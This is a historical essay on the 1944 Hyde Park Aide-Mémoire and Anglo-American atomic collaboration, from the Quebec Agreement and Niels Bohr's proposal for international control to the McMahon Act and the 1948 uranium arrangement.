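# The Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire of 1944: atomic secrecy, Bohr's proposal and the promise to Britain

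## What did Roosevelt and Churchill agree at Hyde Park?

The Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire is a secret three-paragraph record of a conversation about the atomic bomb between US President Franklin Roosevelt and British Prime Minister Winston Churchill. An aide-mémoire is a short note of what people said or agreed, less formal than a treaty. The two men initialled this one in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, less than a year before the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. They rejected a proposal to tell the world about the bomb, accepted that they might use it against Japan, and promised that their countries would keep working together after the war. They also ordered inquiries into the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had urged them to discuss the subject with other powers.

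The promise of postwar collaboration followed two years of quarrelling over what the Americans would tell the British, and its wording is hard to understand without knowing about that quarrel.

### How Britain lost its lead

In 1940 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that fissions most readily, where other scientists had assumed tons. A government committee code-named MAUD followed up the calculation and reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) describes how the report prompted Roosevelt's scientific advisers to act. That October Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that they coordinate the work or even run it jointly. Churchill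 took until December to reply, and the two programmes stayed separate.

Within a year the positions had reversed. The United States entered the war and spent heavily on the work, which the US Army took over as the Manhattan Project. By 1943 the American government had invested roughly twenty times as much as the British, according to an opinion article in the UK Defence Journal. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British bomb project, code-named Tube Alloys, warned Churchill in July 1942 that Britain should bargain for a merger while it still had something to contribute.

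Roosevelt and Churchill had already agreed on unrestricted sharing in June 1942, also at Hyde Park. But nobody wrote the agreement down, and as Kimball notes, this allowed the Americans who ran the project to be ignorant of it, or to pretend to be. In December 1942 Roosevelt approved a much narrower rule, under which Britain would receive only what it could use during the war. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, defended the rule to Roosevelt's aide Harry Hopkins, writing that giving information to people who wanted it for postwar purposes would "decrease security without advancing the war effort". The director of Tube Alloys came from Imperial Chemical Industries, and American officials also feared that the company meant to build a postwar business on American research.

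The Americans stopped sharing information about heavy water production, electromagnetic separation of uranium, the properties of plutonium and the design of the bomb. The British retaliated by holding back their scientists, and the exchange then ended. In February 1943 Churchill complained that the US War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (*Prime Minister Churchill to the President's Special Assistant (Hopkins)*, 1943).

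Britain considered building a bomb alone. Its planners estimated that this would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that the bomb would probably still come too late to affect the war in Europe. They advised approaching Washington again first. Roosevelt gave way in May 1943 but did not tell Bush, and officials on both sides had a draft only after further meetings in London in July.

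### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement at Quebec on 19 August 1943. The text, in Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943), has five articles. In the first three, the leaders promised never to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent, and not to share information about it with third parties without mutual consent.

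Under the fourth article, the President would set the terms on which Britain shared in any postwar industrial or commercial advantages, because the United States was bearing most of the cost of production. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President might consider "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". This was a large concession that directly addressed the suspicion about Imperial Chemical Industries. Churchill had told the Americans in London that Britain cared about having the weapon after the war, not about trade.

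Under the fifth article the two governments set up the Combined Policy Committee, a body of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian that sat in Washington. It was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes over the agreement's meaning. The same article graded the exchange of information:

- Committee members and their immediate technical advisers would exchange everything.
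- Scientists in the two countries would exchange research and development fully, if they worked on the same part of the field.
- For the design, construction and operation of large plants, the committee would approve special arrangements case by case, where these helped to finish the project sooner.

The last of these mattered most for the future. The large plants were American, and a country that wanted its own bomb after the war would need to know how to build them. Yet that knowledge was to be shared only if doing so would speed up the wartime project. The agreement had no end date, and some of its promises, such as the one never to use the bomb against each other, clearly extended beyond the war, but the exchange of information did not clearly do so. In *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, Arneson, the State Department's atomic energy adviser,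 later described the agreement's sole object as finishing the weapon during the war then in progress. That reading was convenient for an American official, but the preamble supports it, since the leaders justified pooling their resources by "our common safety in the present War".

Churchill knew the terms guaranteed Britain little. In a minute of May 1944 that Kimball quotes, he admitted that later generations might judge him too trusting, and added of the Americans, "I have no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us."

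### The three paragraphs

Churchill and Roosevelt returned to the subject after their second Quebec conference, in September 1944. Churchill reached Hyde Park on the 18th and left late on the 19th. The talks were informal and Roosevelt, as usual, kept no minutes, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the visit. The aide-mémoire is therefore almost the only evidence of what they agreed there about the bomb. Its text survives in the copy that Churchill sent Henry Stimson the following summer, enclosed with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

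In the first paragraph of the aide-mémoire, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the idea of informing the world about Tube Alloys "with a view to an international agreement regarding its control and use", and wanted the matter kept in "the utmost secrecy". The idea was Bohr's, though the paragraph does not name him, and his proposal was narrower than the wording suggests.

The same paragraph then turns to Japan. Once a "bomb" was available (the quotation marks are in the original), the two countries "might perhaps, after mature consideration" use it on Japan. They were also to give the Japanese a warning that "this bombardment will be repeated" until Japan surrendered. That phrase fits a warning given with or after the first bomb better than one given before it. The wording about using the bomb is heavily hedged, considering that the two leaders were funding the largest weapons project in history.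 On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein counts the passage among the few signs that Roosevelt accepted using the bomb first, and against Japan in particular, whereas earlier he had seemed to think of it as a deterrent against Germany. Wellerstein also cautions that the passage doesn't show that the leaders had cities in mind.

The paragraph did not order the use of the bomb or give the British consent that the Quebec Agreement required. *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (Bundy and Makins, 1945) records that Field Marshal Sir Henry Maitland Wilson conveyed that consent separately, on 4 July 1945. Kimball doubts that the "mature consideration" ever took place, because Churchill did not take the question to his cabinet or his chiefs of staff.

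In the second paragraph, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that "full collaboration" between their governments on Tube Alloys, for commercial as well as military purposes, "should continue" after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

The Quebec Agreement had tied the exchange of information to a wartime project. The Hyde Park aide-mémoire improved Britain's position by extending collaboration beyond the war and letting neither side end it without the other's consent. On paper, an American president could not stop sharing unless Britain agreed.

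The aide-mémoire also dealt with commerce. In 1943 Churchill had left Britain's commercial share to the President's sense of fairness, but in 1944 commercial development became part of the joint work. The two leaders did not mention the earlier article, so it is unclear whether this cancelled it. They could have meant that Britain was now an equal partner in industry as well, or that the two countries would develop atomic power together while the President still decided how to divide the proceeds. Officials seem to have assumed that the old article survived. Arneson describes negotiators still working after the war on an exchange of letters to free Britain from the commercial restrictions, which would have been unnecessary if the aide-mémoire had already lifted them.

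The aide-mémoire also left "full collaboration" undefined, whereas the Quebec Agreement had specified three grades of exchange and a committee to rule on them. The collaboration that was to "continue" was already limited. On 19 September itself, the Combined Policy Committee formally approved an arrangement for the British and Canadian reactor laboratory in Montreal. The laboratory would receive data from American research reactors, but nothing from the production reactors at Hanford and nothing on the chemistry of plutonium. An American official could have read the promise as a commitment only to continue this limited exchange.

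In the third paragraph, the leaders wanted inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to make sure he was responsible for "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians". The paragraph has the same wording in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) and in the transcript of Churchill's copy in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (1944). The museum's transcript is a poor guide to the promise to Britain, however, because its second paragraph lacks the words about military and commercial purposes.

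Roosevelt began the inquiries himself on 22 September, when he called Bush to the White House along with his chief of staff, Admiral William Leahy, and Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell. Bush (1944) recorded in *Bush's Memo of Conference* that the President was "very much disturbed in regard to security" and asked how much Bohr knew and whether people trusted him. Bush and Cherwell spoke up for Bohr, saying he was an important physicist who had contributed to the project and brought valuable information about German work.

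### Two sets of initials

The same meeting is the best evidence of how seriously Roosevelt took the promise to Britain. Bush found him strongly in favour of complete exchange with the British after the war "in all phases", apparently on the understanding that the two countries would use the bomb jointly or not at all. Roosevelt said this in front of Cherwell, and it went at least as far as the aide-mémoire, so it is hard to argue that he had initialled the paper merely to please Churchill.

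As far as Bush's record shows, Roosevelt spoke of his talks with Churchill at Quebec but did not mention the text agreed at Hyde Park three days before this meeting. Leahy had received a copy to hand to Cherwell. Bush, who was responsible for advising the President on this subject, seems to have been the only man in the room who did not know about it. He was already embarrassed because he thought that too close a tie with Britain could damage relations with the Soviet Union but could not say so in front of Cherwell.

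Three days later Bush took the matter to Stimson. According to Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944), Bush complained that the President had negotiated with Churchill without the Americans who had studied the question, and had thought it "only part way through". Stimson was equally disturbed, and doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to change his mind. Bush and Stimson were the two officials best placed to carry out the promise, and both objected to the policy behind it before they had seen the text.

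The aide-mémoire was a personal commitment by Roosevelt as head of government. He did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty or tell Congress about it, and apparently only Hopkins and Leahy among his advisers knew of it. Leahy, who never believed the bomb would work, later had a muddled memory of what the two leaders had said.

The Quebec Agreement was also secret, and Congress learned of it only in 1947, but it had a formal text and a standing committee that met under it. The UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943), an entry in its treaty database, lists the agreement as a bilateral treaty in force from the day of signature. The aide-mémoire still had nothing comparable when Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945.

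The promise to Britain was legally weak because Congress had never approved it and could legislate against it. Congress did so in the McMahon Act of 1946, which barred most sharing of atomic information with other countries. The UK Defence Journal article argues instead that the promise did not bind Harry Truman, Roosevelt's successor, because so few people knew of it. That obscurity explains why Truman's officials were slow to act on the promise, but wider knowledge of it would not have fixed the legal weakness.

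### The missing copy

The heading of the aide-mémoire gives the date as 18 September, but Churchill's private secretary, John Martin, wrote "actually 19th" in the margin of the British copy. Roosevelt's copy has no such correction, and a handwritten "18. 9" appears under Churchill's initials. Martin was at Hyde Park and had reason to be careful, and historians generally accept his date.

Martin also noted that one copy stayed with Roosevelt. After the President's death, American officials could not find it. They discovered this in June 1945, when Wilson cited the aide-mémoire in the Combined Policy Committee and the Americans had no text to check. Stimson asked Anderson for a photocopy. A special section of the British Air Ministry photographed the document, a "trusted officer" flew the photograph out, and Churchill sent it to Stimson in July, at the time of the Potsdam Conference. Although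 the War Department now had the wording, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, still doubted that the document was genuine until the American copy turned up years later.

The missing copy of the aide-mémoire was reportedly among the papers of Vice Admiral Wilson Brown, Roosevelt's naval aide. The usual explanation is that a clerk who had never heard of Tube Alloys thought the paper was about naval guns or boiler tubes. The State Department's editors describe a copy in the Roosevelt Papers at Hyde Park, which confirms part of this account, but they don't explain why it disappeared. The clerk's mistake seems to be inferred from where the paper was, but it is plausible, because "Tube Alloys" was a British code name chosen to mislead, and the Americans called the project S-1.

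The State Department printed Churchill's photocopy in its volumes on the Potsdam (or Berlin) Conference, but replaced the third of its paragraphs with a row of dots, leaving the first two in full. A reader who relied on that version would learn that Roosevelt and Churchill had refused to inform the world, but not that they had also ordered inquiries into Bohr.

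## What did Niels Bohr propose, and would it have worked?

Bohr wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb before they used it. They would then begin talks on international control, meaning rules for atomic energy that all the major powers accepted. He did not suggest giving away the design or announcing the project to the public. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt and Churchill rejected the suggestion that they inform "the world", which was not quite what Bohr had proposed.

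Niels Bohr was one of the founders of quantum physics, and his institute in Copenhagen had drawn physicists from many countries. Until the autumn of 1943, he thought that nobody could build an atomic bomb during the war. Then he escaped from German-occupied Denmark to Sweden, and the Royal Air Force flew him to England. In London he learned how far the bomb project had got. He joined the British team and spent the first weeks of 1944 at the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, but he was already worrying about what would happen after the war.

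### The argument

Bohr put his case to Roosevelt in a memorandum dated 3 July 1944 and developed it in another of March 1945. Both were secret until he published long extracts in his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (Bohr, 1950). His reasoning is fairly simple, though his prose is roundabout and Oppenheimer remarked that even wise men had failed to understand him.

Bohr first argued that no government could keep the science secret, because physicists everywhere had worked out the principles before the war. He made this point most directly in a letter to Roosevelt of 7 September 1944, whose English text appears in *On the fortieth anniversary of the victory of the Soviet people* (1985), a feature in a Soviet physics journal. The letter added that Germany's defeat would presumably put German atomic expertise within reach of all the victors, including the Soviet Union.

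Only the Americans and British had the engineering, and Bohr expected that lead to be short. The work had taken less effort than anyone anticipated, and researchers kept finding easier ways to produce the material. By March 1945 he thought that any country with large industrial resources might soon be able to make bombs. He warned that "any temporary advantage, however great" might matter less than "a perpetual menace to human security". Stimson (1945), the US Secretary of War, took much the same view in *Memorandum discussed with the President*. He told Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not keep its monopoly indefinitely.

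Bohr thought that only an agreement could prevent an arms race, and that it would require each country to open its industry and military preparations to the others. Governments would never accept this unless they trusted one another, so the timing of the first approach was important. While the bomb was unfinished and the allies were still fighting a common enemy, the Americans and British could raise the subject "in a spirit of friendly advice". If they waited, the same approach might have "the appearance of an attempt at coercion", which no great power would give in to.

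The published extracts never name the Soviet Union, referring instead to "partners" and "the united nations", but Oppenheimer was clear that Bohr meant Roosevelt, or someone with his authority, should talk to Stalin. Bohr asked for very little disclosure at the start. In the March 1945 memorandum he suggested that governments need only ask each other what they would do if the known possibilities of atomic physics came true, so an envoy could have begun with a hypothetical question.

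Bohr also had an answer to the objection that Stalin was untrustworthy. He argued that the talks would themselves test Soviet intentions, because the powers could judge each other's sincerity only by asking what concessions each would make.

### What he left open

Bohr left the politics to "the responsible statesmen". He did not say what the United States should do if Stalin refused or agreed and then cheated, or what would happen to bombs already built. His only comment on a possible refusal was that an understanding "could hardly fail to result" once the partners had considered the consequences of declining. This was optimistic, and it is hard to reconcile with his wish to avoid coercion, since one obvious consequence of declining was facing an American monopoly.

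Bohr was a little more definite about enforcement. In March 1945 he proposed a right to supervise every major industrial and military enterprise, with a standing committee of experts to keep the rules up to date. He believed inspection could work because making the explosive material took an unusual and distinctive effort.

Others later drew up the detailed plans for international ownership. In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and a panel under David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to own and run the dangerous parts of the atomic industry, and Bernard Baruch took a revised version to the United Nations. The failure of that plan is poor evidence against Bohr's proposal, because he had wanted talks before the bomb existed and the United States made the 1946 offer after it had dropped two. Oppenheimer, who sat on Lilienthal's panel, recalled that Bohr was unhappy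 with its work, partly because it did not make abolishing secrets central enough.

### How the proposal reached the leaders

Anderson, the minister in charge of Tube Alloys, was Bohr's first important supporter. He had already tried to widen discussion of the postwar future within the British government, but Churchill gave him little encouragement. Anderson and Lord Halifax, the British ambassador in Washington, liked Bohr's ideas but would not back him officially. Bohr therefore approached Roosevelt through a friend, Felix Frankfurter, a US Supreme Court justice who was close to the president.

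*Niels Bohr's mission for an 'open world'* (Aaserud, 2006) draws on the records of the Niels Bohr Archive, which Aaserud directed, to describe what followed. Frankfurter indicated that he already knew about the project, and Bohr explained his ideas. Frankfurter took them to Roosevelt and reported that the President was impressed and wanted to discuss the postwar situation with Churchill. He encouraged Bohr to carry that message to London.

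Frankfurter, a judge without clearance, had given Bohr a message from the President to the Prime Minister, and nothing in writing from Roosevelt supported it. When Roosevelt discussed Frankfurter with Bush in September, however, Bush gathered that the President had claimed to know nothing about the subject and had told Frankfurter nothing new. Roosevelt may have been describing a later visit, or playing down a conversation that he should not have had.

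In April 1944, Bohr received a letter at the Soviet embassy in London from Peter Kapitza, a Russian physicist who had worked in Cambridge until the Soviet authorities stopped him from returning there in 1934. Kapitza had heard of Bohr's escape and invited him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr and the British Secret Service agreed that this might be a veiled invitation to join a Soviet bomb project. He worked closely with the Secret Service on a friendly reply declining the offer, so the British government knew about the contact from the start.

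Bohr saw Churchill on 16 May, three weeks before D-Day. Sir Henry Dale, the President of the Royal Society, had feared that Bohr's "mild, philosophical vagueness of expression, and his inarticulate whisper" would defeat him. The meeting went as badly as Dale had feared. Churchill and his scientific adviser, Cherwell, bickered, and Bohr could hardly get a word in.

Bohr tried again by letter six days later. In *Bohr Letter to Churchill*, Bohr (1944) compared the project's engineers with alchemists and its reactions with those inside stars, praised Anglo-American friendship, and passed on Roosevelt's supposed message. He mentioned possible competition and the problem of control, but he did not mention the Soviet Union or propose disclosing anything, so Churchill could have read the letter without learning what Bohr wanted. Oppenheimer knew of no reply.

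The meeting with Roosevelt on 26 August seemed to go much better. The President warmly praised the memorandum and promised to raise it with Churchill at Quebec. In his follow-up letter of 7 September, Bohr suggested that scientists who had known each other before the war might help to prepare the ground, "with entire regard to security". Oppenheimer thought that this letter may have had "unhappy consequences". Anyone who knew about Kapitza's invitation could have read the letter as a request to open a private channel to Moscow.

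After Hyde Park, Churchill told Cherwell that Bohr "ought to be confined", or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes". Aaserud attributes Churchill's suspicion mainly to Kapitza's letter and, to a lesser extent, to Bohr's conversation with Frankfurter.

The Americans responsible for the project did not share this suspicion of Bohr. In a memorandum of 23 September, which Atomic Archive reproduces, Bush told James Conant, a chemist and his closest colleague in atomic matters, that he and General Groves saw little danger that Bohr would reveal the more secret parts of the work. They supposed that he had talked to Frankfurter only about well-known physics. The day before, Bush had told Roosevelt that Frankfurter must have learned of the project from another man, who had also taken his worries to the President's wife.

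Bush did not know what Bohr was proposing either. He believed that Bohr wanted immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace kept by joint British and American control of the bomb. The last of these is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush's views were nearer to Bohr's than he realised. He told Roosevelt that he expected open publication of the science after the war and hoped the Russians would take part, and that the government should disclose almost everything once the bomb had been used or the war had ended. He and Conant had sent Stimson a paper on postwar policy only days earlier, but Roosevelt had settled the matter with Churchill before hearing their advice. The real disagreement between Bush and Bohr was over whether to approach the Russians before or after the bomb was first used, and nobody put that choice clearly to the President.

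### Churchill's case for secrecy

There are no minutes from Hyde Park, so historians have to infer much of Churchill's reasoning from what he did before and after the meeting. His position was more defensible than his remarks about Bohr suggest.

Bohr was asking for a dictator to be told something that could not be taken back, in the hope that he would respond well. A government that stayed silent could still speak later. Bohr argued that delay would destroy the value of the offer, which is a fair reply, but it assumes that the offer had some value to begin with.

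Silence also preserved a bargaining advantage. Stimson's diary, quoted in the US State Department's *Editor's Note*, records that after Churchill read Groves's report on the first bomb test in July 1945, he no longer worried about giving the Russians information and was inclined to use it as an argument in negotiations. This suggests that he had objected less to Stalin knowing about the bomb than to telling him before it could strengthen the Western position. Bohr feared that the bomb would be used for bargaining in this way.

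Churchill could have found another good argument in Bohr's own letter to Roosevelt. Bohr wrote that any leaked news of American success, "however scanty", had probably made other countries work harder. An official statement from the President would have been much more convincing than a leak.

### What Soviet intelligence already knew

By the time Bohr reached London, the Soviet government had known about the British work for two years. Rudolf Peierls, the physicist whose calculation had started the British project, recounted the historian David Holloway's findings in a 1995 review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books. A Soviet agent in London reported in September 1941 that Britain had decided to build a bomb. Soviet intelligence also obtained the MAUD report, almost certainly from the British civil servant John Cairncross. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov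 guessed that there was an American project because American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear physics, and he wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

The Soviets' best source was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos from 1944. In June 1945 he gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Fuchs was already spying inside the project when British and American leaders ordered inquiries into Bohr, who had told the Secret Service about his letter from Russia.

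Stalin made surprisingly little use of all this during the war. The Soviet project began in earnest only at the end of 1942, under the physicist Igor Kurchatov, and it remained small and short of uranium. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an account of Holloway's book, includes a KGB officer's explanation that Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into ruinous spending. Stalin told Kurchatov "Ask for whatever you like" only after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, so Bohr was right that the monopoly would be short. The best estimates are that the Soviets could have tested a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any spying, so even perfect security would have extended the monopoly by only two or three years.

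The espionage also weakens Bohr's argument about surprise, because Stalin already knew that his allies were building a bomb and hiding it from him. By 1944 telling him could no longer have prevented his resentment, although it might have eased it, and each month of silence gave him more reason for it.

Beria's doubts, however, support Churchill's position. If Soviet leaders were holding back because they half suspected a trick, confirmation from Roosevelt could have started the crash programme a year early. I think the harm would have been limited, because Kurchatov lacked uranium, and much of what he later used came from East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which the Red Army had not yet reached.

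### Would Stalin have responded?

Holloway thinks an early approach would probably not have led to international control. "Even if Stalin had been informed, he would still have wanted a bomb," he writes in a passage that Carnegie Quarterly quotes. In his view, Stalin feared the American monopoly more than the weapon, and the obvious remedy was a Soviet bomb. American restraint would not have changed this, because the bomb would have affected the balance of power even if American diplomats had never mentioned it.

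According to Peierls, Holloway's evidence on the 1946 negotiations supports the same conclusion. Stalin suspected that international control was a device to make the American monopoly permanent. He would have refused the Baruch plan even without its most objectionable feature, a control commission on which the Soviet Union had no veto.

A defender of Bohr can reply that this evidence comes from after Hiroshima, when the damage was done. In 1944 Stalin had not yet decided that the bomb was urgent, and he might have been easier to deal with. But if he did not think the bomb important, he had little reason to open his factories and military preparations to foreign inspectors to control it. Bohr's proposal would have required great changes from a state as closed as Stalin's, and Oppenheimer records that Bohr knew this. Bohr hoped that the offer of partnership would change the character of Soviet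 policy.

Kapitza's fate is also discouraging. Bohr had hoped that scientists could help build trust between governments. After the war Kapitza wrote to Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, urging international cooperation on peaceful atomic energy. Beria considered such thinking dangerous, and by mid-1946 Kapitza had lost his place in the atomic project.

In the Institute for Advanced Study's *Churchill and the Bomb*, Graham Farmelo credits Bohr with being the first to see that building the bomb without telling the Soviet Union would almost certainly lead to an arms race. An arms race did follow, but that does not show that telling Stalin would have prevented it.

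A smaller but more plausible benefit is that earlier consultation might have eased Soviet fear of the American bomb a little, even if both sides had gone on to build bombs. Holloway argues that Stalin expected the Americans to threaten him with the bomb, and that Soviet negotiators took a hard line to show they could not be intimidated. This helped break up the wartime alliance faster than Stalin may have intended. In an interview for American Experience's *Soviet Reactions to Hiroshima*, Holloway also said that Soviet leaders saw the bombing as directed against their country.

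The Americans eventually tried a weak version of Bohr's idea. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised Truman and Stimson on atomic policy, agreed that the President should raise the subject with Stalin at Potsdam. There, Truman walked over to Stalin without his interpreter and mentioned a powerful new weapon that he was thinking of using against Japan, but he said nothing about control. In a passage quoted by Hillsdale College, Churchill wrote that he watched from a distance and felt certain that Stalin had missed the importance of the news. Churchill was wrong about what Stalin knew, but he may have been partly right that Stalin had made little of it.

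Oppenheimer admired Bohr more than almost anyone, yet he saw nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope" of a different outcome. He still thought the attempt would have been worthwhile for its effect on the Americans, who might have lost their "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy".

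## Why did the United States stop sharing with Britain?

American officials stopped most of the sharing when the war ended. Clement Attlee, who replaced Churchill as prime minister in July 1945, later complained to Truman that the Americans had cut off information as soon as Japan was beaten, pending new arrangements. Congress made the halt a legal ban with the McMahon Act of August 1946, which is usually blamed for ending the sharing.

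### "Full and effective cooperation"

Attlee went to Washington in November 1945 to restart the exchange. On the 15th he, Truman and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, publicly declared that they would ask the United Nations to set up a commission on atomic energy. The next day they signed a short secret memorandum, which Arneson quotes. They wanted "full and effective cooperation in the field of atomic energy", agreed to keep the Combined Policy Committee and the trust that bought uranium for both countries, and asked the committee to work out the details.

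They did not define the phrase. A working paper that General Groves and Sir John Anderson signed the same day provided for full cooperation in basic research, but left the design and operation of plants to case-by-case arrangements, much as the Quebec Agreement had. In December the committee appointed a small group to turn this paper into an executive agreement, which a president can make without the Senate's approval. According to the committee's minutes, the new agreement was to replace the Quebec Agreement completely, including the article that let the President set Britain's commercial terms.

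Two problems then stalled the talks. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires members to register their international agreements with the United Nations, which publishes them. The American members feared that a published deal with Britain would damage the negotiations on international control. Meanwhile, Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium. The Americans doubted that they should help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war.

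In April 1946 the British suggested avoiding Article 102 by signing nothing new and recording the basis of the governments' cooperation in the committee's minutes. The American members, with Canadian support, answered that this would still change the Quebec Agreement and need registering. Their objection is hard to take at face value, because in January 1948 the same three governments recorded a much bigger change in the committee's minutes and kept it secret.

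The committee reached deadlock on 15 April, and Attlee cabled Truman the next day. He argued that the phrase could not mean less than a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. He said cooperation had to include engineering knowledge, which had built up in the United States because the wartime division of labour had put the large plants there. Truman prints his reply of 20 April in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an instalment of his memoirs. In it he called the language "very general" and said that nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help build another atomic plant, and that he would not have signed if they had.

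The Groves–Anderson paper supports Truman's position on plants. But Truman also maintained that the phrase covered only basic science, which went further than his own negotiators had. The American draft of the new agreement offered each country the information "required for their respective programs of atomic development", and Attlee said his officials had made clear that the British programme included large plants.

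King, the third signatory, would not take sides. In May 1946, Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee had urged King to take a strong position and that King had declined. The Canadians instead sent a letter pointing out that they had given the Americans full information about their reactor site at Chalk River, where an American official worked permanently. Acheson thought the letter was a way of avoiding any interpretation, though the arrangement it described sounds much more like Attlee's idea of cooperation than Truman's.

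Neither Truman nor Attlee seems to have made much of the Hyde Park aide-mémoire. Truman argued that the Quebec Agreement had created no postwar duty to help Britain with atomic plants, and asked only whether the November memorandum had changed that. He did not address the aide-mémoire, the one document that dealt directly with collaboration after Japan's defeat, although the War Department had held a copy since July 1945. In the extracts that Truman printed, Attlee argued from the Quebec Agreement and the history of the joint effort. His foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, was blunter in June 1947. A State Department (1947) telegram from London records him saying there was a feeling that the United States had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park. The Americans replied that the law now forbade a full exchange.

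### The McMahon Act

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator, introduced his bill in December 1945. Many atomic scientists disliked a rival bill that the War Department had drafted, and McMahon offered them civilian control and much less secrecy. The original section of his bill on information was about spreading it. Truman supported the bill, and on 2 February 1946 he told McMahon that the new Atomic Energy Commission should be able to "carry out at once any international agreements" on subjects including the dissemination of information (Truman, 1946). At that stage the bill still left room for an arrangement with Britain.

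Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected in September 1945 with evidence of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The story became public in February 1946 because Groves leaked it, according to *Liminal 1946* (Wellerstein, 2013). Groves was not very worried about the ring, since he had kept the Canadians away from anything he thought really important, but the leak badly hurt the campaign against secrecy. It also hurt Britain, because one of the spies, Alan Nunn May, was a British physicist from the Montreal laboratory. A London court sent him to prison on 1 May, while Attlee and Truman were still arguing about plant designs.

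In April the Senate committee rewrote the bill. It created a category called restricted data, which covered information about making or using atomic weapons, producing the explosive material and using that material for power. This information was secret unless the commission decided that publishing it would do no harm. The committee also barred exchanges with other nations on industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The bill made no exception for wartime allies. Wellerstein attributes the added secrecy largely to the spy scare, and notes that it satisfied most of the bill's strongest opponents in Congress, who had thought the bill too lax.

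The Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 1 June. The House added FBI checks and a possible death sentence for espionage, and passed it by 265 votes to 79 on 20 July. Truman signed it on 1 August. Sharing was still possible under a later treaty approved by the Senate or a later agreement approved by Congress, either of which would override the Act. The aide-mémoire did not qualify, because it predated the Act and had neither form of approval.

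Most members of Congress voted without knowing what Roosevelt had promised. They knew that Britain had worked on the bomb, because both governments had said so in August 1945. In the Commons debate of 30 October, one speaker deduced from the published reports that Churchill and Roosevelt had made secret arrangements, and the MP Raymond Blackburn alleged that an agreement at Quebec had given the Americans a near monopoly of industrial development (Hansard, 1945). Congress could have asked about these claims, but it could not read the agreements themselves.

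Truman could have told Congress about the British claim. On 7 June, while the bill was before Congress, Attlee sent him a long cable saying that Britain was entitled to the information "both by the documents and by the history of our common efforts". Truman says in his memoirs that he could not state any policy to Britain until Congress had acted. So he left the cable unanswered, and Congress passed the bill without hearing the claim.

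McMahon reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have acted differently if he had known about the agreements. The story appears to rest on Churchill's word. A reader's comment under Wellerstein's article gives an unsourced version in which McMahon did not know of Britain's role in the project, which cannot be right. McMahon may well have said something like this to a visiting prime minister, but it is poor evidence of what Congress would have done. According to a later State Department record, two senators who learned of the Quebec Agreement in 1947, Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper, were "very disturbed" that it required British consent before the United States used the bomb. They urged the administration to get rid of it.

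### Uranium for information

Britain still had uranium that the Americans needed. In July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee assigned all the jointly purchased uranium to American weapons for as long as the war lasted. The British members put on record that this left them without a reserve, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*. In July 1946 the two countries agreed to split new ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo, equally for the time being. Britain had no large reactors to put it in, so its stock grew to about 3,200 tons by the end of 1947, while the American programme ran short.

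American officials reopened negotiations that December. Robert Lovett, the Under Secretary of State, told the committee that he had brought the talks forward to keep the subject out of the congressional debate on the Marshall Plan, on which Britain was counting. According to the December minutes, he preferred to "start afresh" rather than argue over "out-of-date and controversial texts". The British delegates arrived with instructions from their cabinet not to ship any uranium, but they went home halfway through the talks and came back ready to give some up. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, attributed this change to a frank warning that no Western country would be secure if American bomb production faltered.

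The result was the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948, an informal working arrangement that the three governments recorded in the committee's minutes. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1948, Volume I* prints the text and the uranium figures. The American programme needed 2,547 tons in each of the next two years, and would receive everything the Congo produced in those years. If American reserves fell too low, Britain would make up the difference from its stock. Britain could keep the 2,030 tons its own programme needed until the end of 1949: 600 tons to load two reactors, 770 tons in processing and 660 tons in reserve. This made roughly 1,170 tons of the British stock available to the United States. An official of the Atomic Energy Commission told senators that some of its operations would have had to close without the deal.

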